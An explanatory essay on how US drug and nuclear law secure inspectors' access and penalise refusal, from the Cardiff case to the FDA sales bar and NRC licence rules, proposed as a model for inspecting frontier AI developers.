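# Rights of Entry and Penalties for Refusing Inspection as a Model for Access to AI Labs

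## What is a right of entry, and why does it need a penalty for refusal?

A right of entry is a legal power for an official to go into a regulated place and examine it, whether or not the owner agrees. Governments use such rights to supervise work that the public cannot watch, in food factories, drug plants, nuclear reactors and mines. British officials call this a "power of entry". The UK government's guidance *Powers of entry* defines it as a statutory right for a person, usually a state official, to enter defined premises for specific purposes, such as inspecting them, dealing with an emergency or searching for evidence.

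Companies that develop the most capable AI systems also do much of their consequential work out of public view, which raises the question of whether inspectors could have a comparable right to enter their premises. A right of entry is worth little if the owner can refuse the inspector without penalty, and the US Food and Drug Administration was in roughly that position for eight months in 1952 and 1953.

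### What an inspector may do

"Inspection" covers several separate powers, and a legislature can grant one while withholding the rest. The current US statute on food and drug inspections, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 374*, shows how finely these powers can be divided. It governs inspections by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates food, medicines and medical devices.

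Under section 374, FDA officers who show their credentials and give written notice may enter, at reasonable times, any establishment that makes or holds these goods for interstate commerce. Once inside, they may examine the equipment, materials, containers and labels. In a plant that makes medicines, they may also see any file or paper that bears on a violation, except pricing data, financial data, most personnel data and some research data. In a food plant, their access to records depends on further conditions. In 1989 John Fleder, who ran the Justice Department office that handles the FDA's court cases, wrote in *Administrative Inspections by the Food and Drug Administration* that the agency's authority over books and records is narrower than its authority over the building.

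Officers may also take product samples for testing, and must leave a receipt. Since 2012, the FDA has been able to demand records from a drug maker before a visit or instead of one, at the company's expense. A 2022 amendment also gives it access to the electronic systems that hold clinical study records. The inspection power is weakest when it comes to questioning staff, because officers may ask questions but no clause in section 374 obliges employees to answer.

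### What a refusal can cost

Refusal means any denial, delay or limiting of an inspection. Fleder describes cases in which firms let inspectors into only some areas, or would not allow photographs or samples. Legislatures can penalize such conduct in several ways.

The simplest penalty is a fixed fine, which the company can look up beforehand. A daily fine keeps growing until the company complies. A criminal charge can reach individuals as well as the firm. In February 1986, a pharmaceutical company and two of its officers pleaded guilty to felonies under the provisions that punish refusing the FDA.

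The main purpose of a court order, by contrast, is to get the inspector through the door. It is usually an administrative warrant, a court's permission for a regulatory inspection, which requires a lower showing than a criminal search warrant. According to Fleder, his office generally reviewed the FDA's warrant requests within 48 hours, or within a few hours in emergencies. He thought the threat of prosecution might encourage immediate access but could not ensure it, so the government kept warrants in reserve.

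The heaviest sanctions target the business itself. A regulator can revoke the licence a company needs to operate. The law can also impose a sales bar, which makes it illegal for a company to sell a product because it refused inspection, as modern US drug law does.

### United States v. Cardiff

On 31 March 1950 two FDA inspectors asked to enter a plant in Yakima, Washington, that processed apples for shipment to other states. Ira D. Cardiff, president of the company that owned it, refused. The government prosecuted him under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938.

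Section 704 of the Act authorised officers to enter a factory "after first making request and obtaining permission" from the owner or whoever was in charge. Section 301(f) made it an offence to refuse entry or inspection "as authorized by section 704". Together, the sections seemed to give factory owners the right to refuse entry while making it a crime to do so.

In *United States v. Cardiff* (1951), the trial judge in the Eastern District of Washington reasoned that Congress had mentioned permission only so that inspections would happen at reasonable times, and that the public had no positive protection without a right to inspect. The FDA's notice of the case, *Alleged refusal to permit factory inspection*, gives the penalty as $300 plus costs.

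Cardiff appealed and won. In *Cardiff v. United States* (1952), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought the government's reading made the words about obtaining permission absurd. The court read the law as punishing only an owner who grants permission and later withdraws it.

In *United States v. Cardiff*, decided on 8 December 1952, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Cardiff should go free but did not adopt the appeals court's reading of the Act. Justice Douglas found problems either way he read it. If the crime was withdrawing permission, it was unclear how long an earlier permission bound the owner and whether it had to concern the same inspection. If the crime was withholding permission from the start, the Act gave "conflicting commands". Neither reading gave a factory manager fair warning that refusing inspection was a crime.

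The government told the Court that it needed factory inspections because they were the source of about 80 percent of the violations it discovered, and it had too few inspectors to enforce the Act by sampling finished goods at random. Douglas answered that all of this might be true but would not "make sense out of the statute".

The Court held that Congress had not clearly used its power to compel inspections, not that it lacked the power, so Congress could cure the defect by redrafting. On 2 March 1953 John Fogarty, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, introduced *H. R. 3604* (1953), whose only change was to replace the phrase about requesting and obtaining permission with "after first giving written notice to". The penalty clause could stay as it was, since there would now be a duty for it to enforce. In a statement on the bill, *A Bill to Authorize the Food and Drug Administration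 to Make Inspections* (1953), Fogarty argued that the plants most likely to refuse were those where conditions were "most unsafe and unsanitary".

A different bill, H.R. 5740, became law, and the Monthly Catalog's *Public laws, 83d Congress* lists it as Public Law 217. It took effect in August 1953 and kept Fogarty's central idea that inspectors needed credentials and a written notice instead of permission. Inspectors also had to give a fresh notice for each inspection, work within reasonable limits, finish promptly and, before leaving, give the owner a written report of any insanitary conditions they had seen. According to Fleder, Congress considered and rejected proposals to allow inspection only with the firm's consent or a judge's warrant. The constitutional argument about warrants continued. Courts later ruled that a proprietor could turn away an inspector who had no warrant, which led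 the FDA to issue guidelines on how to get one (Lehnhard, 1973, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*).

### When refusing pays

The appeals court in Cardiff's case also illustrated why an owner might refuse inspection. Many growers sprayed their apples against insects, and fruit from some orchards arrived with enough residue to harm whoever ate it. Making that fruit safe required costly treatment. The judges posed a hypothetical in which Cardiff found so many apples in need of treatment that his season would end in a loss, and shut out the inspectors for that reason. No court found that he had done this. An owner in that position would weigh a season's losses against a $300 fine.

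The general condition is simple. A company gains by refusing when the expected loss from what inspectors would find exceeds the expected penalty for refusing:

p × L > q × F

Here p is the chance that inspectors find a violation, L is what that finding would cost the company, q is the chance that the penalty for refusing is imposed, and F is the size of that penalty.

Suppose a company has one product, which will earn $1 million in profit a day for the next 400 days. Its managers think there is a 20 percent chance that inspectors would find a defect costing $50 million to fix, so the expected loss from admitting them is $10 million. Suppose also that a refusal has a 90 percent chance of being penalized.

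If the penalty is a fixed fine of $1 million, refusing costs $0.9 million on average, and the company comes out $9.1 million ahead by keeping the inspectors out. The fine would have to exceed about $11.1 million to make refusal the more expensive choice. If the managers already know about the defect, p is 1 and admitting the inspectors costs the full $50 million, while refusing still costs $0.9 million on average. Fogarty's remark about unsafe plants follows from the same calculation, since a company with more to hide gains more by refusing when the fine is fixed.

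If the fine is replaced with a sales bar that lasts as long as the refusal, a company that never gives in risks losing $400 million of profit, or $360 million after allowing for the 10 percent chance of escaping the bar. That is far more than either the $10 million or the $50 million. A short refusal doesn't help much either. A company that gives in ten days after the bar takes effect has lost $10 million in sales and must still face the inspection, so the delay helps only if the company can use the time to repair or conceal what the inspectors would have found.

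A company may still refuse inspection when the penalty is a sales bar. If inspectors would find something that ended the product, admitting them would cost the company $400 million and refusing would cost $360 million, so it would refuse. Even then, the public is better off than under a fine, because the dangerous product still leaves the market in nine cases out of ten.

The formula simplifies the decision to refuse. A warrant can reduce the gain from refusal to a few days' delay, whereas the formula assumes that refusal keeps inspectors out for good. A manager who risks a criminal record may choose differently from the shareholders, but the formula treats the company as a single decision-maker. It also counts only what inspectors would find, although an inspection can stop production or expose trade secrets, so even a company with a clean record may have reasons to resist. Still, the FDA's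 experience fits the basic idea. Fleder reports that in fiscal year 1988 the agency carried out more than 20,000 inspections and asked the Justice Department to obtain warrants in only twelve cases. The number of refusals must have been higher, since a visit or telephone call from a government lawyer was sometimes enough to change a firm's mind.

### Why a frontier developer is hard to see into

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable AI models. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. When a developer releases a model to the public, outsiders learn a fair amount about it without any legal power. Users report faults, researchers run tests, and journalists and competitors pay attention. Outsiders can buy access to the model and test it, much as the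 FDA could buy a box of apples and test it for spray.

Such a purchase is impossible with internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. They argue that the versions a company uses internally can differ a good deal from the ones it sells. Developers often remove safeguards for their own researchers, using "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let a model read private code, run programs on company servers or start training other models. Staff can also keep adjusting these systems without the fixed versions that a public release imposes, so a system inspected on Monday might have changed by Friday.

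Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else can, and judged that governance of this stage appeared to be absent at the time. California and New York have since passed laws that address internal use, but Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that neither state had an independent means of checking what developers report. They also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know where to look, but only oversight could compel developers to provide it. A federal bill they examine would let officials request code, data and model weights, but the officials would first have to know which company to ask.

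Internal deployment also makes refusal more attractive. A sales bar doesn't penalize a developer for refusing inspection of a model it uses only internally, unless the bar also covers the models it does sell. Even a developer with nothing to hide may want to refuse for fear that an inspection could leak its weights. US drug law developed around products headed for market. The FDA's right of entry covers places that make or hold products for interstate commerce, and when Congress opened drug makers' records to inspectors in 1962, it exempted people who make drugs solely for research and not for sale.

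## How does US drug law punish a company that refuses inspection?

The FDA regained a working right of entry in 1953, and for almost sixty years the penalties for refusing inspection fell mainly on the person or company that refused. In 2012 Congress added a penalty on the drugs themselves. If a drug maker delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection, the drugs from that plant become illegal to sell, even if nothing is wrong with them.

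### How the sections fit together

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets out the rules in several sections. Section 704 (21 U.S.C. § 374) contains the right of entry. Officers must use it "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner", but the Act does not define "reasonable". The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), its guidance on what counts as refusal, repeats the agency's long-held view that its authority extends to whatever the purpose of the inspection reasonably requires.

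Section 301(f), the clause under which the government prosecuted Cardiff, still prohibits refusing entry or inspection, and section 301(e) prohibits refusing to let officers see or copy records they are entitled to. Under section 303, a first offence is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. A repeat offence, or one intended to defraud or mislead, is a felony that carries up to three years.

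A conviction for refusing inspection does not in itself stop a firm from selling the same drugs. Congress closed that gap in 2012 with the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, which added a clause to section 501, the section that defines an adulterated drug. Most of section 501 concerns filth, impurity and poor manufacturing. Under the new clause, section 501(j), a drug also counts as adulterated if it comes from a factory, warehouse or other establishment whose owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". In August 2017 Congress extended the clause to medical devices.

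Section 501(j) covers more conduct than the criminal offence in section 301(f), which mentions only refusal. Section 501(j) also mentions delaying or limiting an inspection. If a plant admits an inspector but makes her wait a week for its batch records, its managers could argue that they never refused her anything. The drugs may still be adulterated under section 501(j), and section 301(a) makes it an offence to ship an adulterated drug across state lines.

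The penalty depends on the plant's conduct, whoever owns the drug. A company that hires a contractor to make its tablets can lose the right to sell them if the contractor turns an inspector away, so the contractor's customers have a reason to press it to cooperate. The clause also seems to cover existing stock, since it applies to a drug that "has been manufactured" or held at the plant, without specifying whether this happened before or after the refusal.

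### Enforcing the bar inside the country and at the border

Inside the United States, the government acts against adulterated drugs through the courts. Under section 304 it can bring a case against the goods themselves, have them seized and ask a judge to condemn them. Under section 302 it can seek an injunction ordering the company to stop shipping, and a company that ignores the order is in contempt of court. The government can also prosecute violations, and the misdemeanour offence requires no proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a company president's conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation.

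All of this takes lawyers and time, and the drugs may still be on sale in the meantime. The FDA generally cannot order a drug maker to recall its products, so Section 501(j) makes a domestic drug illegal without physically stopping its sale. *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) describes how the agency uses public letters to encourage companies to act. In one case it quotes, the FDA recommended on 26 March 2025 that Kenil Healthcare, an Indian firm, recall all its unexpired drugs in the US market, and the recall began on 24 April.

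The FDA can stop imports at the border without first proving a violation in court, because section 801(a) lets it refuse goods that merely *appear* to be adulterated. It issues import alerts, which are standing notices that tell field staff which firms' shipments they may detain without examining them. *Import Alert 66-79* (2026) covers foreign drug makers that refuse inspection. Field staff may hold every shipment of the products listed under a firm's name on the alert's Red List. Stopping goods at the border is the FDA's strongest means of putting pressure on foreign plants, because a US warrant cannot compel entry to a factory in another country.

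The FDA used import alerts against firms that refused inspection before section 501(j) existed. In November 2010 it created Import Alert 99-32 for firms that refused a foreign inspection, according to *US FDA Published Brand New Import Alert Category* (2010), a press release on BioSpace from a consultancy that advises importers. At the time, officials had to treat a refusal as a sign of some other violation, and they were still using this reasoning in 2016. When the Chinese drug maker Jiangxi Yuneng refused an inspection, RAPS, the news service of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reported the explanation that refusal "combined with other evidence" gave the appearance of a violation. Under section 501(j) the refusal is itself the violation, so the FDA needs no other evidence.

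Import Alert 99-32 now covers food. According to *FDA Guidance on Refusal of Inspection by Foreign Food Establishments or Governments*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, food is also subject to a stricter rule, under which the FDA must refuse entry to food from a foreign plant if either the plant or its government refuses inspection.

The FDA's *Import Alert 89-16* (2025) is a separate list for devices and still uses the older reasoning. If a foreign device maker refuses inspection, its devices *appear* not to meet manufacturing standards and so appear to be adulterated under a different clause, section 501(h). That presumption applies only to imports, so the 2017 extension of section 501(j) mattered most for device makers inside the United States, whose products the FDA could not stop at a border.

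### What counts as delay, denial, limiting or refusal

The 2012 statute required the FDA to publish guidance on what the four verbs in section 501(j) meant. The FDA published guidance for drugs only in October 2014 and replaced it in June 2024, mainly to add devices. The new version also reflects two later laws, a 2017 requirement to announce routine device inspections in advance and a 2022 extension of the FDA's power to request records remotely. The FDA received comments on a December 2022 draft but made no substantial changes, according to its notice in the *Federal Register*.

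*Delay.* A company can delay an inspection before it starts, by rejecting the proposed date or asking for a later one without a reasonable explanation. One FDA example of delay after the investigator arrives is a firm that leaves her in a conference room, without the documents or people she needs, for long enough to interfere with her work. Producing records slowly also counts.

The FDA accepts some delays. A plant that makes a drug only once a month may ask for an inspection date when production will be running, since an inspector would learn little from idle machines. A firm may also need time to translate records, fetch them from another site or compile a very large number of them, in which case it should agree with the FDA on how long this will take.

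The FDA interprets *denial* as any behaviour meant to prevent an inspection or stop it from being completed, including deception. A firm might falsely claim that it makes no drugs, or send its staff home for the day and tell the investigator that nothing is in production. The FDA may accept an honest explanation, such as that the plant was shut for scheduled maintenance when an investigator arrived unannounced, or that nobody who could answer her questions accurately was immediately available.

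*Limiting* an inspection means letting the inspector in but showing her less than the law allows her to see. Some plants stop production so that she cannot watch it, or let her watch only briefly. Others withhold samples or hand over only some of the records she asked for. A company may, however, require her to follow its documented gowning procedures before entering a sterile area, or keep her out of an area for which federal workplace rules require training she has not had.

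The FDA goes into detail on electronic records, because a company can hand over a file that it has made much less useful. It objects to firms that delete columns from a spreadsheet, export a report without all its data fields or lock a worksheet so that investigators cannot search, sort or analyse it. If a company says the electronic version is the original, it must provide an electronic copy when asked. Investigators could not run their own queries on a printout.

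Obstructing photography may also count as limiting the inspection if the investigator decides that she needs the pictures. Investigators use photographs to record things like rodent infestation, badly maintained equipment and visible contamination. The two explanations that the FDA says it might accept for obstructing photography both concern damage to the product, for example because a chemical reacts badly to being photographed.

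*Refusal to permit entry or inspection* includes doing nothing, such as leaving a door locked, not answering the investigator's calls when people are clearly at work inside, or failing to reply when the FDA tries to schedule a visit. The FDA also lists failing to reply as an example of delay. It says that the four categories overlap, and a company gains little by arguing about which one fits, since each leads to the same status for its products.

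### Records requested from a distance

The 2012 statute added section 704(a)(4), which lets the FDA demand a drug maker's records without a visit. The company must supply them within a reasonable time, and the FDA can request only records an inspector could lawfully have seen on site. Congress extended the power to device plants and certain other facilities in December 2022.

In June 2025 the FDA issued final guidance, *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments*, on how it examines companies remotely. Companies must comply with requests under section 704(a)(4), and food importers must comply with requests for records showing that they have checked their foreign suppliers. Livestreamed plant tours and screen-sharing sessions are voluntary. A company can decline one without breaking the law, although the FDA can still send an inspector.

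The sales bar does not clearly cover remote requests. Section 501(j) punishes interference with "an inspection", and Hartmann and Oestreich, citing the June 2025 guidance, point out that the FDA does not consider remote assessments to be inspections under section 704(a)(1). In its 2024 guidance, the FDA reasons that a company that fails to send records requested for planning a visit may delay or limit that visit. This reasoning makes sense when a visit is planned, but it is harder to apply when the records are meant to replace one, because there may be no inspection to delay.

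In practice the agency treats both situations alike at the border. Its alert for foreign drug makers covers firms that refuse to respond to a mandatory remote assessment, even if no visit was planned. The distinction matters less for domestic firms, because section 301(e) makes it an offence to refuse access to the records whether or not the request is part of an inspection.

The FDA uses these requests heavily abroad. In the year to September 2025, it reviewed requested records 141 times to support decisions on drug applications, and 74 percent of the requests went to foreign manufacturers, according to its *FY2025 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. For the same year, Hartmann and Oestreich found 22 warning letters, which are formal notices of violations that ask the company to correct them, that followed such requests. Thirteen of the letters went to firms in China and only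 one to a domestic firm, Cellebration of Puerto Rico. In all but two of the 22, the FDA stated that the firm was on an import alert. The exceptions were Cellebration, whose products are not imported, and one of the Chinese firms.

Not all of these 22 companies had refused anything, since the FDA also sends warning letters when a firm supplies its records and they reveal poor manufacturing. Redica Systems, a company that sells data on drug inspections, mentions both cases in its summary of the FDA's 2022 figures. The largest group of that year's 28 import alerts was for plants that ignored records requests or whose records showed faults, but the summary does not count the two separately.

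### From the inspector's notice to the import alert

A company can end up on the FDA's list of device firms refusing inspection without turning inspectors away. On 21 December 2015 Biosensors, a maker of heart stents, received notice that the FDA wanted to inspect it. The agency gave it five days to reply. RAPS (2016) reported that, according to a company spokesman, the reply was late because of the holidays and the company had never refused. The FDA put it on the list anyway. The spokesman said the company was coming off the list by 19 January.

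That is the spokesman's account, but it fits the rules the FDA later set out, under which silence can count as refusal. It also shows how quickly an import alert can put pressure on a firm that wants to keep selling in the United States. The agency didn't need a warrant or a court hearing, and it didn't have to show that any stent was defective.

Biosensors was the fifth company on the list. The other four were Intop Tech and Shanghai Realov of China, Sewa Medicals of India and Morris Engineering Works of Taiwan. All four were still there in September 2025, when the list had six names. Intop was listed in May 2013, so its devices had been subject to detention for more than twelve years. The alert may do little harm to a firm that has given up on US customers or never had many.

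The path for a drug maker is similar but usually includes a warning letter. An investigator who meets resistance reports it, and agency officials decide what follows. In *Inside Warning Letters*, Li (2025) analyzed letters issued since January 2020 and found that they came an average of 124 days after an inspection. Li advised companies not to take a month or so of silence as good news. An import alert can arrive sooner. In warning letters that follow records requests, the agency typically tells the company that it is already on import alert.

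These letters can concern partial cooperation as well as refusal of entry. In 2008, according to Redica Systems' *Delay, Denial, or Limiting of Inspections Since 2008*, the FDA wrote to Tomita Pharmaceutical of Japan because the company had refused to provide copies of production records, laboratory records and written procedures. The investigators were at the plant and wanted the copies to review later. The drug law did not bar sales for such conduct at the time, but the same refusal would now clearly count as "limiting" an inspection.

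Once a firm is on the drug list, field staff should generally keep detaining its products until the FDA has completed an inspection. An importer can ask for the release of a particular shipment by showing that its contents do not appear to be adulterated. This is an odd requirement, since the products count as adulterated because the firm refused inspection. For devices, the FDA says explicitly that laboratory results are not enough. Reports from private inspectors don't end the detention either; they only help the FDA decide which plants to visit first.

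This makes a short refusal more expensive than the simple calculation in the previous section suggested. Suppose the same imaginary company, whose product earns $1 million a day, makes the product abroad. It refuses inspection, is listed at once, and gives in after ten days. If the FDA then needs another ninety days to send a team and finish its inspection, the refusal costs the company $100 million in profit instead of $10 million, because the company cannot end the bar just by giving in.

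### How often companies refuse

Recorded refusals are rare. Hartmann and Oestreich examined 135 warning letters that followed inspections of drug and biologics firms in the 2025 fiscal year. In four cases, the firm had refused entry or kept investigators from areas or documents they needed. The firms were Jagsonpal Pharmaceuticals and Unexo Lifesciences of India, Tianjin Darentang Jingwanhong of China, and Brands International of Canada. The FDA made 1,248 drug quality inspections that year, or roughly 300 for every letter over a refusal. This ratio is approximate because some letters concerned inspections from the year before or of other kinds. Redica Systems counted only twelve warning letters for delayed, denied or limited inspections from 2008 onwards.

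Import alerts are more common than these letters. FDAnews' *Three Chinese Drugmakers Added to Import Alert Lists* reports that in April 2016 Jiangxi Yuneng became only the sixth Chinese drug maker listed for refusing inspection. The drug list has since grown a great deal, and the length of its May 2026 edition suggests it names well over a hundred firms. ECA Academy's *Pharmaceutical Industry*, a summary of FDA data by a training organisation for drug manufacturers, reports that the agency put 49 sites on import alerts in the 2021 fiscal year. The reasons included refused inspections, refused records, failed laboratory tests and bad inspection results, so the figure is only an upper limit on that year's refusals.

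The pandemic probably explains part of the growth. Thousands of firms around the world started making hand sanitizer, which US law treats as a drug, and many later left the market. In August 2023, for example, the FDA added Beattie's Distillers of Alliston, Ontario, to the drug list. The distillery presumably got there through sanitizer and had little reason by then to host an inspector. Because the list includes firms like this, it shows how many firms the FDA has been unable to inspect, but not how many firms with real US sales have chosen to defy it.

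The public also learns little about what most of these companies did. RAPS reported that the FDA had blocked six Asian firms for refusing inspection, but noted that the specifics of their conduct were unknown. Most entries on the drug list consist of a name, an address, dates and product codes. That makes it hard for other companies to tell when the agency will treat a clumsy reply as a refusal.

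### How well the design works

The main strength of section 501(j) is that the government has to prove only that a drug came from a particular plant and that someone responsible for the plant obstructed an inspection. A company cannot defend itself by proving that its drugs are pure. In 1952 the FDA told the Supreme Court in Cardiff's case that it could not enforce the Act by sampling finished goods, and under section 501(j) it doesn't have to. This suits a regulator that wants to inspect a company because it can't judge the product from the outside.

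The clause has no stated exception for small obstructions or for good reasons. The FDA promises in guidance to consider reasonable explanations, but that guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and the agency says that its examples are not exhaustive. A company that follows all of it has good evidence of cooperation but no guaranteed defence. The FDA also cannot win a case merely by citing an example from the guidance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided a week after the 2024 guidance came out, the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. A judge could find that a locked spreadsheet does not "limit" an inspection, or that a missed email is not a "refusal".

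"Limiting" is the verb most open to dispute. Section 704 does not mention cameras, but under the FDA's guidance the investigator decides whether photographs are necessary, and a company that resists risks having its products barred from sale. Section 704 also does not oblige employees to answer questions, yet the FDA counts refusing "access to site personnel" as limiting an inspection. If a court accepted that reading, the sales bar would give the agency some access to staff that Congress did not spell out in the right of entry.

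The FDA can fairly reply that a company with something to hide doesn't need to refuse entry if it can hand over a spreadsheet with a column missing, and that a narrow list of forbidden acts would show it which ways of hiding things remained safe. The guidance also lets companies black out information that section 704 puts beyond the FDA's reach, such as pricing data. A redaction is unreasonable if it hides something the agency is entitled to see. The sales bar can therefore be only as broad as the right of entry, and disputes about refusal tend to become disputes about what the inspector was allowed to see.

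Protecting trade secrets is not on the list of acceptable reasons for withholding access. Instead, the Act forbids officials to disclose secrets they learn during an inspection. A company has to rely on that protection, because it may have to hand over the information before a disagreement about it is settled. A manager who honestly believes that an investigator is asking for too much must decide on the spot whether to comply or risk every product the plant makes. None of the FDA's examples covers a company that politely asks for a warrant.

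A sales bar also hurts customers, and the FDA does not always want to enforce one. In December 2022 it placed drug maker Sun Pharma's plant in Halol, India, on an import alert over manufacturing faults, but conditionally exempted 14 of the plant's products. Although the case did not involve a refused inspection, it shows how hard it is for the agency to bar a supplier that patients depend on. A company whose medicine has no ready substitute may reasonably doubt that the FDA would keep the drug off the market for long.

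## How does a nuclear licence secure the inspector's access?

US nuclear law makes admitting inspectors a condition of operating, whereas US drug law punishes obstruction by taking a company's products off the market. Nobody in the United States may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees civilian nuclear safety, and every licence requires its holder to admit the agency's inspectors. A company therefore accepts inspection in advance by applying, though whether its consent removes the need for a warrant is a separate constitutional question.

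### The statute and the regulation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains very little on inspections. Section 161(o), codified at 42 U.S.C. § 2201, lets the Commission require reports and records from licence holders and provide for whatever inspections "may be necessary to effectuate the purposes" of the Act. Congress set out the FDA's powers in detail but left the details of nuclear inspections to the regulator. The NRC's *Question and Response Report* (2010), written in reply to an international review, cites section 161(o) as the legal basis for the agency's inspections and 10 CFR 50.70 as the regulation that implements it.

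That regulation covers reactors. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a licence holder must let the Commission's representatives inspect its records, premises, activities and nuclear materials, so far as these relate to the licence and the inspection serves the purposes of the Act. The regulation has no list of protected files like the drug law's exemption for pricing and financial data. The Act's purposes include those of section 105, which concerns competition between companies, so inspectors can have reasons other than safety.

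The duty to allow inspection begins before a reactor exists, since it covers licence applicants and holders of permits to build a plant. The Commission cannot revoke a licence that an applicant does not yet have, but it can decline to grant one.

### An office inside the plant

The NRC typically stations two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, according to Nilsen's CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026). One NRC employee told her that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them "significant safety findings".

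Under 50.70, the plant must give inspectors a rent-free office if the NRC requests one. The operator pays for heat, light and cleaning, and the NRC brings its own furniture and communication equipment. The suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet (about 23 square metres), enough for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting colleagues. The office must have full access to the facility. It must also have visual and acoustic privacy, which makes it harder for managers to see who comes to talk to the inspector or to overhear them.

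A nuclear plant's resident inspector already has a desk on site, whereas an FDA investigator has to get into a drug plant for each new inspection, which gives the company a chance to stall.

### Access equal to an employee's

The central provision, 50.70(b)(3), requires a plant to give its resident inspectors, and any others whom the NRC's regional office names as likely to visit, "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must first identify themselves and follow the plant's controls for security, radiation protection and personal safety. The rule gives inspectors employee-equivalent access, and the European Union applies a comparable standard to AI models.

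The standard ties inspectors' access to that of employees, so the law doesn't have to list every room an inspector may enter. Such a list would go out of date, and a company could argue over anything missing from it. Instead, the company sets the level of access when it decides what its employees need to do their jobs. It can't easily lower that level for inspectors alone, because anyone can compare their access with that of the staff.

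The rule's wording still leaves room for argument. By October 1979 an NRC inspector had questioned the entry procedures at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, and the owner had written to the agency about it. NRC staff held that inspectors must have immediate access without an escort, except in certain areas. *Inspector Access to Facilities* (1980), a memo by an NRC lawyer, considers plants that require training before entry. Read literally, access "equivalent" to that of employees would allow a plant to ask an inspector to complete the same training as its employees, but not a longer course designed for inspectors. It is less clear which employees the rule refers to, since a control-room operator and an accountant can't go to all the same places.

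To preserve surprise, 50.70(b)(4) also requires power reactor operators to ensure that their employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site, unless the inspector asks them to. A guard who phoned the control room to warn that an inspector was on her way would put the plant in breach, even if the inspector had passed through the gate without delay.

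The NRC uses the employee-equivalent standard at other large facilities too. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has nearly identical wording for uranium enrichment plants. FindLaw's *§ 10.72.82 Inspections and tests* covers storage sites for spent reactor fuel, whose operators must also perform, or let the NRC perform, any tests it thinks necessary.

Smaller users have a lighter duty, much closer to the FDA's right of entry. Under the NRC's *§ 40.62 Inspections*, a company licensed to hold uranium or thorium as raw material must let the agency inspect "at all reasonable times" and must produce its records on reasonable notice.

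### Private interviews and accurate answers

The NRC has firmer powers to question staff than the FDA has. Part 19 of its regulations lets inspectors consult workers privately, as much as the inspectors think necessary for a thorough inspection. Workers may also approach an inspector in private about a suspected violation. Part 19 doesn't force anyone to talk, but section 161(c) of the Act lets the Commission subpoena any person to testify or produce documents.

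Under another regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, the information a reactor operator gives the Commission and the records it must keep have to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Section 30.9 places the same duty on companies that use radioactive materials in industry and medicine. A manager can keep an inspector away from something by locking a door or by telling her it is somewhere else. The accuracy rule lets the agency punish the false statement without showing that anyone refused entry.

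### The penalties for obstruction

The mildest formal response is a notice of violation, a written finding that a company has broken a rule. The NRC grades violations by severity, and its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees* lists the notices for the top three levels alongside fines and orders. A notice may propose a civil penalty, a fine that needs no criminal conviction. If the company doesn't respond, the NRC can issue an order imposing the fine.

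The maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation, per day. The NRC (2026) did not raise it this year because a government shutdown had interrupted the collection of the inflation data it needed to calculate an increase.

The NRC normally grades faults at power reactors by colour, from green to red, according to how much risk they add, and these findings do not usually lead to fines. The NRC explains in its enforcement documents that violations that may affect its ability to oversee a plant, such as obstruction, instead go through the traditional process of notices and penalties. An operator that blocks an inspector therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the reactor was safe all along. Section 501(j) is equally strict with drug makers.

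Even a large daily fine might not be enough by itself. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would bring in $960,000 a day at full power, and the maximum daily fine for one violation is less than 40 percent of that. An owner trying to hide a fault could pay the fine for a while and keep running, although fines for several violations at once could exceed the reactor's income. Suspending the licence would stop all income while the owner still had to pay for staff, security and the care of the fuel.

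The NRC can do this under 10 CFR 2.202, the procedure for orders that modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Breaking any of the Commission's regulations can be grounds for such an order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules for spent-fuel stores. The company must answer the order and may ask for a hearing. If the agency finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, the order takes effect immediately, and a hearing request does not suspend it.

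### Three companies that kept inspectors away

The clearest cases of obstruction come from small companies that hold radioactive materials. S&M Testing Laboratory in Puerto Rico owned portable gauges that contain a radioactive source, and it stored them at a place its licence did not authorise. From May 2007 to August 2008, the company ignored the NRC's letters and telephone calls, which the agency treated as a deliberate failure to allow inspection. In March 2009 the NRC proposed a fine of $16,250 for this, the unauthorised storage and poor security. The company did not respond, and in June the NRC ordered it to pay.

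In August 2010 the president of S&R Engineering, also in Puerto Rico, falsely told the NRC that the company had transferred its gauge to another licence holder. The gauge was in an unlocked closet in the company's office. The agency cited the company both for giving inaccurate information and for failing to allow an inspection, because inspectors could not examine a gauge they had been told was elsewhere. In January 2012 it proposed a fine of $14,000 for these and other violations. By then S&R was more than two years late in answering an earlier order and still had the gauge, so an order evidently has little effect on a company that has stopped responding to its regulator.

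KTL Roudebush Testing of Kansas City, which used radioactive iridium to photograph the inside of metal parts, lost its licence. In April 2003 two inspectors asked for its maintenance records, and the owner produced forms that were blank apart from the device identifiers, the dates and his signature. He claimed that a former employee had entered the missing 2002 records into a computer, but the former employee denied it.

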